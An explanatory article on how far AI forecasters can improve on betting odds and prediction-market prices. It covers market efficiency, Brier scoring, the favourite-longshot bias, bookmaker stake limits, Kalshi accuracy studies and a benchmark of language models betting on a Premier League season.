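# Where AI forecasters can add value over betting odds, prediction markets and financial prices

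## Prices as forecasts, and what makes a market efficient

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A buyer who pays 40 cents for a contract that pays one dollar breaks even in the long run if such events happen 40% of the time, so traders, journalists and researchers commonly read the price as a probability. They can read betting odds the same way after a little arithmetic. They can also infer probabilities, less directly, from some financial prices, such as interest-rate futures, which move with traders' expectations about central banks. An event's implied probability is the probability calculated from a market price or betting odds after removing the operator's margin.

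Anyone can look up most of these prices for free, and many of them are hard to beat. AI forecasters, a newer source of probabilities, use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to research a question and estimate a probability. If an AI forecaster returns 70% for an event that already trades at 70 cents, its user learns very little. Its value depends on how much it improves on the price, and the room for improvement depends a good deal on how the price was formed.

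### How opinions become a price

On the US exchange Kalshi, every Yes contract is matched with a No contract. In the example from Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*, one user pays 60 cents for Yes and another pays 40 cents for No. At settlement, when the exchange officially decides the outcome, whoever was right collects the full dollar. If more people want Yes at 60 cents than want No at 40, the Yes buyers have to offer more, and the price rises until the two sides match.

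In 2004 the economist Charles Manski complained that nobody had shown why the resulting price should equal the traders' average opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered with a simple model in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. Each trader has wealth y and believes that the event has probability q, and the contract costs π. If traders care about the logarithm of their wealth, which makes them wary of very large bets, each one buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average of the traders' q, weighted by wealth. This weighting improves accuracy if good forecasters tend to grow rich by trading.

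Manski's own model ties the price much more loosely to the average belief. It assumes that traders bet everything they have whenever they disagree with the price, however slightly. A price of p is then compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p², as Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) recount in *Makers and Takers*. For a 40-cent contract, that range is 16% to 64%. Few people bet like that, though. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders are more cautious and their opinions are moderately spread, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief, with wider gaps near zero and near a dollar. So the price, read in the usual way as a probability, is a fair approximation of what traders believe on average. Whether those beliefs are accurate is a separate, empirical question.

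### Who sets the price

A traditional bookmaker posts odds and takes the other side of every bet. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that bookmakers adjust those odds rarely and only slightly, and take large positions on games instead of matching one group of bettors against another. The odds are therefore a price set by one firm. Whelan, in *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, shows how this can skew them. Suppose the Buffalo Bills have a 70% chance of beating the Miami Dolphins, and bettors are right on average but individually off by up to ten percentage points. The most optimistic Bills fan would accept decimal odds of 1.25 (a winning dollar returns $1.25) and get back 87.5 cents per dollar on average. The most optimistic Dolphins fan would accept odds of 2.5 and get back only 75 cents. A profit-seeking bookmaker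 can therefore charge more for bets on the underdog, even though bettors as a group judge the teams' chances correctly. This produces a favourite-longshot bias, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones.

On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) illustrates this with a Betfair market on the football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025. One customer backs Italy with £1 at odds of 4.3, and another, who "lays" Italy (bets against it), puts up £3.30. Betfair holds the £4.30 and pays it to the winner, less a commission, typically 2% of winnings. Demand moves the odds directly. The offers at 4.3 covered only £135 of bets, and once customers took them all, the best odds on Italy would fall to 4.2.

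The same match shows how to convert odds to implied probabilities. Customers could back Germany at 1.93, the draw at 3.9 and Italy at 4.3. One divided by each of these gives 51.8%, 25.6% and 23.3%, which add up to 100.7%. The extra 0.7 points are the margin, which here goes to the customers who posted the odds, not to Betfair. Dividing each figure by 1.007 removes the margin and gives 51.4%, 25.5% and 23.1%. If a bookmaker builds a larger margin into the odds on longshots, dividing every figure by the same number distorts the probabilities.

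Kalshi works much like Betfair, but with prices in cents. Its order book lists outstanding offers, which makers post and takers accept. Bürgi and colleagues give a snapshot from May 7, 2025, of a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72, so buying both would have cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. An offer to sell No at 72 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 28, so the best buying and selling prices for Yes were 28 and 32 cents, a gap known as the spread. Depth, the amount one can trade before the price moves, was only $33.60 at 32 cents, then $3,336 at 33. Kalshi's headline figure of 28% was the price of the last trade. A forecaster who put the true chance at 31%, above the headline figure, would still have found neither Yes nor No worth buying.

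Some prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. A forecaster in these markets can trade until the price equals their own probability.

### What efficiency means

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so trading on that information earns nothing extra after accounting for costs and risk. Competition pushes prices toward this state. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a sign of higher future value buy, which raises the price until it reflects the news.

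Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorts the evidence by kind of information. In a weak-form efficient market, past prices do not help investors earn unusual returns. Semi-strong efficiency extends this to all public information, such as company accounts and official announcements. Under strong-form efficiency, even private knowledge, such as what a company's directors know, gives no advantage. Formally, Fama treats trading on the information as a "fair game", meaning that its expected return beyond the normal reward for risk is zero.

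An AI forecaster mostly reads news and public web pages, so semi-strong efficiency is the obstacle it usually faces. Fama wrote that disagreement among investors is no sign of inefficiency unless some of them can consistently evaluate the available information better than market prices imply. An AI forecaster might manage that by reading more, or by reading the same things more carefully. Lecture slides by Franzoni (2026) quote a 1992 definition by Burton Malkiel that suggests a thought experiment in which everyone is told the information and we see whether the price moves. If publishing an AI forecast would move a price, either the price did not yet reflect what the forecast adds or traders think too highly of the forecast.

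In a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false", because information and trading both cost money and nobody would pay for information that prices already reflected. He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where the gain from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. This is a claim about returns, so the price can still be somewhat wrong as a forecast. If a contract trades at 40 cents when the true chance is 42%, and a trade costs 3 cents, the market still counts as efficient. A forecaster can therefore be more accurate than an efficient price without being able to profit from trading on the difference.

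Fama considered another difficulty more serious than costs. A return can only be called unusual relative to some model of normal returns, so every test of efficiency also tests that model. This makes it very hard to reach a clear verdict for stocks. The problem is probably smaller for a contract that settles at zero or one dollar within a few days, because the normal return over so short a time is close to zero, unless traders are using the contract as insurance against the event.

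### Scoring a forecast against a price

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, aiming to give forecasters no reason to report anything but their honest probability. His original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

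Dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the market's and subtracting the result from one gives the skill score against the market, which Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compute from the price at the moment of the forecast. A positive number means that the forecaster was more accurate than the price. Take a contract at 40 cents and a forecaster who says 50%:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
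|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the price (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of the forecaster (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Skill score against the market | +0.31 | −0.56 |

Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and a forecaster puts the chance at 50%. One outcome is little evidence of which is more accurate. If the true chance is 50%, then over many such contracts the price's Brier score averages 0.26 and the forecaster's 0.25 (lower is better), for a skill score of about +0.04. If the true chance is 40%, the price averages 0.24 and the skill score is about −0.04. The two tie at 45%. Luck can easily hide differences this small, because on any one contract the forecaster either beats the price by 0.11 or loses to it by 0.09. Even a forecaster who is exactly right needs about 400 independent contracts of this kind before the average gain of 0.01 is two standard errors above zero. The same disagreement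 looks much larger in money, since that forecaster's edge, meaning the expected gain per contract before costs, is 10 cents on a 40-cent purchase.

Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, and a market is well calibrated if its 70-cent contracts pay off 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but Brier warned that it was "not sufficient" to show how useful forecasts are. If 100 contracts all trade at 40 cents and 40 of them pay off, the prices are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose someone can sort the contracts into 50 with a 60% chance and 50 with a 20% chance. These probabilities are just as well calibrated, since 30 contracts in the first group and 10 in the second pay off, but the Brier score drops from 0.24 to 0.20, a skill score of +0.17. The score improves because the sorter's probabilities show discrimination,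 which some papers call resolution, meaning that they differ between questions that turn out differently.

The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. In a worked example by Kolassa with 64 forecasts, these three terms are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, for a score of 0.199. Perfect calibration would only lower the score to about 0.188. Any further gain has to come from better distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't, which takes information or judgment, not just a statistical adjustment.

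A low Brier score can also be misleading. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, points out that a good score is easy to get when events are rare. If 5% of a group of events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. This matters on Kalshi, where about two-thirds of the prices Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90. Forecasters are therefore better judged against the price on the same questions than by their raw scores.

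### How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

Statistical models for sport or finance, called machine-learning models below, are fitted to tables of past data. An AI forecaster works more like a human analyst with a search engine. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. A language model receives a question and searches for news about it, using the results of each search to choose the next query. A single run is unreliable because it may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate (how often such events happen in general), so the system does the research several times independently and averages the probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* adds a supervisor, another model that looks for disagreements between the runs and searches again to resolve them. Language models also tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, answering perhaps 60% where 85% would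 be right, so a statistical adjustment moves their answers away from 50%. One simple version multiplies the log-odds by a constant. Doubling them, for example, turns 60% into 69% and leaves 50% unchanged. When researchers test such systems, they often hide the market price, as Lee and colleagues did, so that the model can't rely on it. In tests on past events, they also have to guard against leakage, which is information from after the forecast date that reaches the model through search or training.

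### Four ways of adding value

In the earlier example, the contract costs 40 cents and the forecaster gives 50%. If such events happen 43% of the time, the forecaster is less accurate than the price, with an expected Brier score of 0.250 against 0.246. But the average of the two, 45%, scores 0.2455, very slightly better than the price alone. Anyone who followed the forecaster and bought at 40 cents would also gain 3 cents per contract on average before fees. Kalshi's fee for takers up to April 2025 is about 1.7 cents at this price, which would leave a little over a cent. If the cheapest offer were 42 cents, the trade would lose money on average after the fee.

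Asking whether AI "beats the market" runs these results together. An AI forecaster can add value in four ways:

- by being more accurate than the price;
- by improving the price when someone combines the two, even if the AI forecast is the less accurate one;
- by earning money after costs;
- by giving a forecast where there is no price.

Combining an AI forecast with the market price helps when their errors differ enough, and the gain depends on the blend weight, which is the AI forecast's share of the average. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a forecaster who moves an automated market maker's price to their own probability has an expected profit equal to their advantage in accuracy. This equality doesn't hold on an order book because of spreads, fees and the effect of the forecaster's own orders on the price. The paper also shows that some betting strategies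 can make money without any advantage in accuracy, as in the example above.

Where no market price exists, testers can't calculate a skill score against the market, so they have to compare an AI forecaster with base rates or human forecasters. These may be much easier to beat. For example, there is no busy market on whether a particular supplier will deliver late, and a manager who needs to know may have only a base rate and colleagues' guesses. An AI forecaster far less accurate than Kalshi's prices could still be the manager's best source.

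## Sports betting odds and the errors left in them

Researchers can measure pricing errors more easily in sports betting than almost anywhere else. Bookmakers quote odds on more than a thousand football matches a week, the results are known within hours or days, and archives of old odds go back decades. An AI forecaster that tries to improve on these odds competes with firms that employ their own analysts and with bettors who have used statistical models since at least the 1990s. The odds contain errors, some large relative to the probability of the outcome, but most are too small for a bettor to profit from after the bookmaker's margin.

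### Removing the margin

If a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.50 on the home team, 4.50 on the draw and 7.00 on the away team in a football match, the implied probabilities are 66.7%, 22.2% and 14.3%. These add up to 103.2% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each by that total gives 64.6%, 21.5% and 13.8%. If the margin falls more heavily on longshots, this method leaves the away team's probability too high and the home team's too low.

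A simple alternative is to subtract the same number of percentage points from each outcome's probability. Here that means 1.06 points each, which gives 65.6%, 21.2% and 13.2%. This takes about 7% off the longshot's probability and less than 2% off the favourite's.

In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) found that subtracting a fixed amount from the implied probability of each type of result works well for football. They averaged the closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers on 479,440 matches, grouped the outcomes by implied probability and checked how often each group came true. After they subtracted 3.4 percentage points for home wins, 3.7 for away wins and 5.7 for draws, the probabilities matched the results almost exactly. This is strong evidence of good calibration, but not of good discrimination.

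The choice of method usually changes a probability by one percentage point or less for an ordinary football match, but it matters far more for an outsider at a racetrack.

### Why longshots cost too much

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting at random would have lost 23% of the money staked, compared with 5.5% for betting on the favourite in every race and 61% for betting on horses at 100/1 or longer. At exactly 100/1, a winning $1 bet returns $101, so the raw implied probability is 0.99%. If such bets lose 61% on average, the horse wins about 0.39% of the time. Removing a margin of, for example, 20% by dividing every horse's implied probability by 1.2 would give 0.83%, more than twice the true chance.

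Correcting this error would improve an AI forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.00002 per horse. Tests that report just the average Brier score can therefore miss errors that matter a great deal to anyone betting on longshots.

Economists have two main explanations for the bias. Bettors may know the chances but enjoy risk, and so accept a worse average return for the possibility of a big payout. Or they may overestimate small chances, perhaps because people find it hard to tell a small probability from a tiny one. Either explanation can be made to fit the odds on win bets perfectly, so Snowberg and Wolfers distinguished between them using more complicated bets, such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order.

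If one horse is at 4/1 and another is at 9/1, bettors are acting as if their chances of winning were 20% and 10%. If the first horse wins, the second has 10 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so its chance of coming second is 12.5%. Multiplying 20% by 12.5% gives a 2.5% chance that the two finish first and second in that order, or odds of 39/1 for that bet, called an exacta. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 44/1. Snowberg and Wolfers found that these were the average odds for such pairs. If bettors instead liked risk, they would accept lower odds, because an exacta is much riskier than a bet on either horse to win.

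Misperception also did better across the whole sample, though neither model was precise. The misperception model's predicted exacta prices were off by 28% on average, against 34% for love of risk. For trifectas, where the bettor must name the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%.

Oxera's *Economics of betting* (2018) suggests that bookmakers' own reactions explain part of the poor odds on longshots, and Whelan's model in the previous section gives one way this can happen. But bookmakers can't be the whole explanation, because the bias was about as strong at American racetracks as in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. The American tracks pool the bets, take a cut and share the rest among the winners, so nobody sets the odds. The bias isn't quite universal, since earlier researchers found no sign of it in several thousand races in Hong Kong and Japan.

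A trusted public forecast might move the odds if bettors misjudge the chances, but if they simply like long odds, they would have no reason to respond to it.

The bias also seems to grow during play. Whelan found that late in matches on the Betfair exchange, even people who backed longshots by posting offers for others to accept lost heavily, while some who backed favourites by accepting offers made money. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found a similar pattern in prediction markets for three sports leagues. Close to expiry, cheap contracts paid off less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones paid off more often.

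### Prices that exploit bettors' tastes

In American football most people bet against a point spread. If the spread is 3.5 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if that team wins by four or more. The bookmaker chooses a spread that makes the two sides roughly equal. The bettor risks $110 to win $100, so they have to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

In *How Do Markets Function?*, an early version of his study of bookmakers, Levitt (2002) examined 19,770 picks by 285 people in a season-long contest. Favourites drew 60.6% of the picks, and in the median game almost two-thirds were on one team. The picks should have split about evenly if the bookmaker had wanted equal money on both sides. The popular bets also did worse. For example, favourites playing away drew 68.2% of the picks in their games, but those picks won only 47.8% of the time.

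Levitt concluded that bookmakers set spreads slightly against the teams that bettors like. He estimated that this raised their gross profit on each $110 bet from $5.00 to $6.16, or 23%. It also left an opportunity for bettors, because away favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time over 21 seasons. Betting against all of them would have won 53.3% of bets and earned a little under 2% of the money staked. A bookmaker can push the spread only about this far before a very simple rule becomes profitable.

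These were contest picks rather than ordinary bets, and the contest gave people some reason to choose unpopular teams. But Paul and Weinbach's *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* also found a disproportionate share of bets on favourites in actual betting data from four bookmakers. So favourites are overpriced in these point-spread markets, whereas longshots are overpriced at the racetrack, and a forecaster has to check a correction from one sport before applying it to another.

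Levitt found little sign that any of the contestants knew better than the bookmaker. Their results looked like coin tosses, and a good record up to a given week did not predict a good record afterwards. However, only about a third of them entered every week, so he had to simulate the missing picks, which made differences in skill harder to detect.

### From opening to closing odds

A bookmaker posts opening odds, then changes them in response to bets, news such as an injury to a key player, and changes in the odds at leading bookmakers. The last odds before the event starts are the closing odds. Bettors usually regard them as the best available forecast because they reflect more information and more money than earlier odds.

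They also use closing odds to judge their own bets. Someone who backs a team at 2.10 has beaten the closing price by 5% if the closing odds, with the bookmaker's margin removed, are 2.00. This measure is much less noisy than winnings, though it works only if the closing price is right. On even-money bets, it takes about 10,000 bets for a true return of 2% to be two standard errors above zero. If the gap to the closing price averages 2% and varies by about five percentage points from bet to bet, 25 bets are enough.

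*Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021) gives some reason to doubt that. Moskowitz used sport to test theories about financial prices. Fama's difficulty with defining a normal return largely disappears in this setting. The result of a basketball game has nothing to do with the state of the economy, so a bet on it should carry no reward for economic risk, and the final score shows what the bet was worth.

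A conference draft by Moskowitz covers 117,442 betting contracts on games in the four main American leagues up to 2013. He compared the price movement between opening and closing with the return from the close to the game's result. The movement should not predict that return if bettors respond correctly to news, whereas the result should on average reverse the whole movement if they move the price for no good reason. For bets on point spreads and total points, about half of the movement was reversed.

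If half of each movement is a mistake, the best estimate lies midway between the opening and closing prices, and the two are about equally accurate, contrary to the usual view. A bettor who beats the closing price by 2% by betting early should expect a gain of about 1%, before the margin. Closing odds are still very hard to beat, but an AI forecaster could perhaps improve on them slightly by partly discounting late movements.

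Part of the error comes from bettors chasing teams that have done well lately, especially early in the season, when nobody knows much about how good the teams are. In the draft, a strategy for professional basketball that combined recent form with measures of which bets looked cheap earned about 2.6% a year before costs, but the bookmaker's cut was about 10%. According to the published article, too, Moskowitz's strategies fail to cover their transaction costs, which would explain why the errors have survived.

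### Models built to disagree

Most people who build machine-learning models for sport try to predict results as accurately as possible. That can be the wrong aim for a bettor, because a model that reproduces the odds never finds a bet worth making.

Suppose a team has a 56% chance of winning, the bookmaker thinks it is 50%, and a margin of 5.3% lowers the odds to 1.90. A model that estimates 52% is more accurate than the bookmaker, but a bettor using it would turn down the bet, because 0.52 × 1.90 is less than one. A model that estimates 65% is less accurate than the bookmaker, but it would lead the bettor to take the bet, which returns 6.4% on average. However, the 65% estimate implies a return of over 23%, so anyone who used it to choose stakes would bet far too much.

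*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) argues mathematically that a bettor can profit from a model that is worse overall than the bookmaker's, provided its errors are sufficiently unrelated to the bookmaker's. This is possible because the bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, while the bettor can choose which prices to accept. Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training the model to be less correlated with the market. Disagreeing with the bookmaker isn't enough, since random guesses would do that too. The bookmaker's prices must also contain errors larger than its margin. The paper mostly leaves the margin out of its calculations for simplicity.

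The method has had some success on past data. In *Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning*, Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2019) fed player statistics into a neural network and spread the stakes across matches to balance expected profit against risk. They trained the network to predict accurately but penalised it for following the bookmaker's predictions. It made cumulative profits over the 2007–2014 NBA basketball seasons, while the alternatives they tried did not do so consistently. The bets were simulated, so the results do not show whether bookmakers would have accepted them.

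Walsh and Joshi (2024) asked whether a bettor should choose the model that picks the most winners or the one whose probabilities are best calibrated. A model that gives a team an 80% chance when the true chance is 60% still picks the more likely winner, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. But at odds of 1.40, its estimate implies an expected gain of 12%, while the bettor actually faces an expected loss of 16%. According to *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024), choosing by calibration gave average returns 69.86% higher than choosing by accuracy, though the difference is probably in percentage points.

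A gap that large is better evidence of how much an overconfident model can lose than of how much a calibrated one can earn. A model that is calibrated across all matches may still be miscalibrated on the matches a bettor selects, because the bets that look best are disproportionately those where the model has made a mistake and the bookmaker hasn't.

### Language models on a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) put five language models in the position of a professional betting team for the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each started with a bankroll scaled to £100,000 and received match records going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' closing odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. Without internet access, it had to write its own machine-learning model and choose its stakes, and it could update that model after seeing each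 matchday's results. Each language model played the season five times.

| Language model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

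Log loss, another measure of accuracy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. A gap of 0.016 is like giving 49.2% to outcomes that the market put at 50%, and a gap of 0.080 is like giving them 46.2%. The comparison covers only the bets that the models placed, where they thought the market was wrong, and on average the market was more accurate.

Bad bet sizing added to the losses. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never managed to use it, and in one run it accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Many runs also failed at ordinary modelling. Of the 25 runs, 22 had no general way of handling promoted teams such as Luton Town, which had just come up and had no Premier League matches in the data. Runs that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for those that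 never did. One GPT-5.4 run worked out that it had no advantage and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was probably the best decision.

The test is limited evidence about AI forecasters because it covers one season and newer models have since replaced all five that it used. It also measures how well a language model builds a statistical model from tables, which is a different task from forecasting with team news. AI systems that read team news have come close to market accuracy on match questions. Leakage is unlikely to explain the poor results. Grady and colleagues found GPT-5.4 recalling the score of a match before betting on it, but such recall would have raised the returns.

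### Getting the bets accepted

Kaunitz and colleagues took the average odds on a football match as correct, rather than forecasting the result themselves, and looked for bookmakers whose odds were far enough above the average. If the average odds on a team were 2.00, for example, their rule was to bet when a bookmaker offered more than 2.22.

In a simulation on closing odds from 2005 to 2015, this rule returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets. They had chosen the threshold using the same data, which inflates that figure, but the rule then returned 9.9% over 6,994 simulated bets on newly collected odds from one to five hours before kick-off. When they next checked by hand whether the odds were available, about 30% had already changed. The bets they could have made returned 5.5%, and 265 real bets of $50 returned 8.5%. The simulations are stronger evidence than these last two stages, which are weak even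 when combined because random betting would have done as well about one time in 11.

Much of the advantage came from choosing the best odds among bookmakers. Random bets at those odds lost 3.3% when placed at closing time and roughly broke even when placed a few hours earlier. With 32 bookmakers to choose from, a bettor can avoid most of their margin without knowing anything about football.

Within months of Kaunitz and colleagues placing their first real bets, bookmakers were inspecting their wagers by hand, refusing some and limiting the stakes on others, in one case to $1.25. The group gave up. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, a study of illegal betting businesses, found a similar, older practice in which the larger businesses offered customers different prices according to how they bet.

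Restrictions like these are a serious obstacle for an AI forecaster that finds real errors, because the bookmaker can detect its skill from the same bets its owner can. They probably also help the errors persist, since successful bettors would otherwise push the odds toward the right level. A betting exchange has less reason to turn winners away because it earns its commission whoever wins, but the amounts available to bet against there can be small.

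Minor leagues and bets on single players seem the most promising places to look for larger errors because fewer people study them, but the evidence is thin. Kaunitz and colleagues pooled 818 leagues, so their returns don't show whether the obscure ones were easier to beat. Moskowitz compared heavily and lightly bet games within the major American leagues and found no significant difference in how far prices overshot. A forecaster also has less information when few people follow a competition, as Luton's promotion showed on a small scale. A bookmaker that is unsure of its odds can protect itself with a wider margin or a lower maximum stake, so larger errors would not necessarily mean larger profits.

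## Prediction-market prices and the errors left in them

Much of the money on prediction markets is also on sport. Sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to an article in Asterisk (2026) whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasts. Up to March 2026, buyers on Polymarket, the other large exchange, spent 37% of their money on sport, 28% on politics and 25% on cryptocurrency prices, according to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026). The remaining contracts, on subjects such as inflation, wars and the weather, are more useful to people who never bet, and there are often no bookmaker's odds to compare them with.

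### Accuracy by subject

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares the prices of 58.7 million Kalshi trades with the outcomes, giving larger trades more weight. The data run to the end of 2025 and cover prices between 5 and 95 cents. The last three columns below show the chance that a 70-cent contract pays off, calculated from Le's estimates, depending on how long it has left to run.

| Subject | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | 70 cents in the last hour | 70 cents, 2–7 days before | 70 cents, over a month before |
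|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.024 | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Finance | 0.156 | 0.000 | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.001 | 67% | 71% | 69% |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.000 | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Crypto | 0.174 | 0.000 | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Sport | 0.185 | 0.000 | 72% | 71% | 81% |

The conversion multiplies the log-odds of the price by a number that Le estimated for each subject and period. It ignores any general tilt toward Yes or No, so the percentages are approximate.

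Political prices had the best Brier score but the worst calibration. They separated events that happened from those that didn't very well, but were too close to 50%. Perfect calibration would have lowered their score from 0.119 to 0.095, a skill score of +0.20 against the market. In the other subjects, recalibration would have improved the overall score hardly at all, so an AI forecaster would have to know something about the individual events to improve on the prices.

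The figure for politics probably overstates the mispricing, because it uses hindsight and rests on a small number of events. Le's political trades come from about 850 events, and the 2024 presidential election alone drew over $1 billion of trading on Kalshi. If Donald Trump's contract trades at around 60 cents for weeks and then pays off, the price looks too low even if 60% was a fair estimate at the time. But Le found the same pattern in most kinds of political contract, including those on governors and the mayor of New York, and found it on Polymarket too.

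Bürgi and colleagues found no special problem with politics when they counted every contract equally and looked only at the last ten days before closing. Weighting explains part of the difference from Le's result. Le's estimate for politics falls considerably when every trade counts equally, because the largest political trades on Kalshi took place at the most distorted prices. One would expect the opposite if big traders were better informed.

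### Comparisons with other forecasts

Kalshi lists several contracts on each economic release, and their prices together give a full set of probabilities for the result. If "inflation above 0.2%" costs 70 cents and "inflation above 0.3%" costs 30 cents, the implied chance of a reading of exactly 0.3% is 40%. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested forecasts built this way on releases since 2022.

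For headline US inflation, the median of Kalshi's distribution on the day of the release missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. The two were about equally accurate on unemployment, and the survey was slightly better on core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Kalshi's advantage on headline inflation was only marginally significant, and may exist partly because its traders can react to news that arrives after economists answer the survey.

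Kalshi's prices on the day of each Federal Reserve meeting always gave the highest probability to the outcome that happened, while interest-rate futures missed by 0.01 percentage points on average. That difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders leaned toward the half-point cut that the Fed then made. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the professionals in the New York Fed's survey. Diercks and colleagues also found some sign that Kalshi's prices overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, perhaps because some traders use the contracts as insurance.

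In a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, as described by the trade publication InGame, Polymarket's traders were also better than Wall Street analysts at predicting which companies would beat earnings expectations.

The record on the 2024 US elections looks much worse. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, an older exchange with limits on stakes, predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges listed different questions, some harder than others, so these figures don't rank them fairly. The figures also don't account for how close each price was to 0% or 100%.

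Their evidence on efficiency is more informative. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and a price rise one day often had little relation to the next day's change or tended to precede a fall. In an efficient market, yesterday's change should not help predict today's.

### Time and trading volume

Prices become more accurate as settlement approaches. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error on Kalshi fell each day over the last ten days and dropped steeply on the final day, but longshots remained overpriced through the close.

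Prices were only modestly more accurate in heavily traded contracts. In the least traded fifth of the contracts studied, with an average of about $1,500 staked, a Yes contract that closed at 10 cents paid off about 8.0% of the time, according to the fitted line. In the most traded fifth, with an average of about $280,000 staked, it paid off about 8.7% of the time. The gap between the 10% implied by the price and the actual payoff rate was therefore about 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.0, a reduction of about a third with nearly 200 times as much money staked.

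*Asterisk* reports a similarly mixed result for Kalshi and Polymarket since 2024. Higher volume was associated with higher accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but the relationship was not statistically significant in shorter markets, which made up about three-quarters of the sample. One possible reason is that a few people betting thousands of dollars each can produce a large volume. Another is that the busiest markets attract people who find the subject entertaining rather than people who know about it.

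Prices in very thin markets can be less reliable. Kalshi's early contracts on Covid cases drew about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a week of December 2021 traded at 3%, and it settled as Yes. A single miss doesn't prove that a 3% price was wrong, but *Asterisk* describes several big misses in these markets. When hardly anyone is trading, the last price may also predate important news. The volume comparison by Bürgi and colleagues can't show how large the errors get in the thinnest markets, because it excludes contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents.

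### Longshots, makers and takers

On Kalshi, buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. The error in probability is much smaller than that loss suggests. If a 5-cent contract pays off 3% of the time, its price is off by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% before fees. The seller pays 95 cents for No and earns about 2%.

Takers, who accept posted offers, lost 31% on the average contract, while the makers who post them lost 10%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Both groups can lose on average because these figures count every contract equally, whatever the stake. Across all the money staked, gains and losses before fees must cancel out.

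Bürgi and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people choose to be makers or takers according to their beliefs. Someone who thinks a 10-cent contract has a 15% chance of paying out will buy at once, for fear of missing it. Someone who puts the chance at 11% would rather offer 8 cents and wait. Takers therefore tend to have more extreme opinions and pay higher prices. This doesn't explain why makers also lose on longshots, so the researchers also assume that everyone tends to overestimate small chances slightly. With both assumptions, the model fits the data fairly well.

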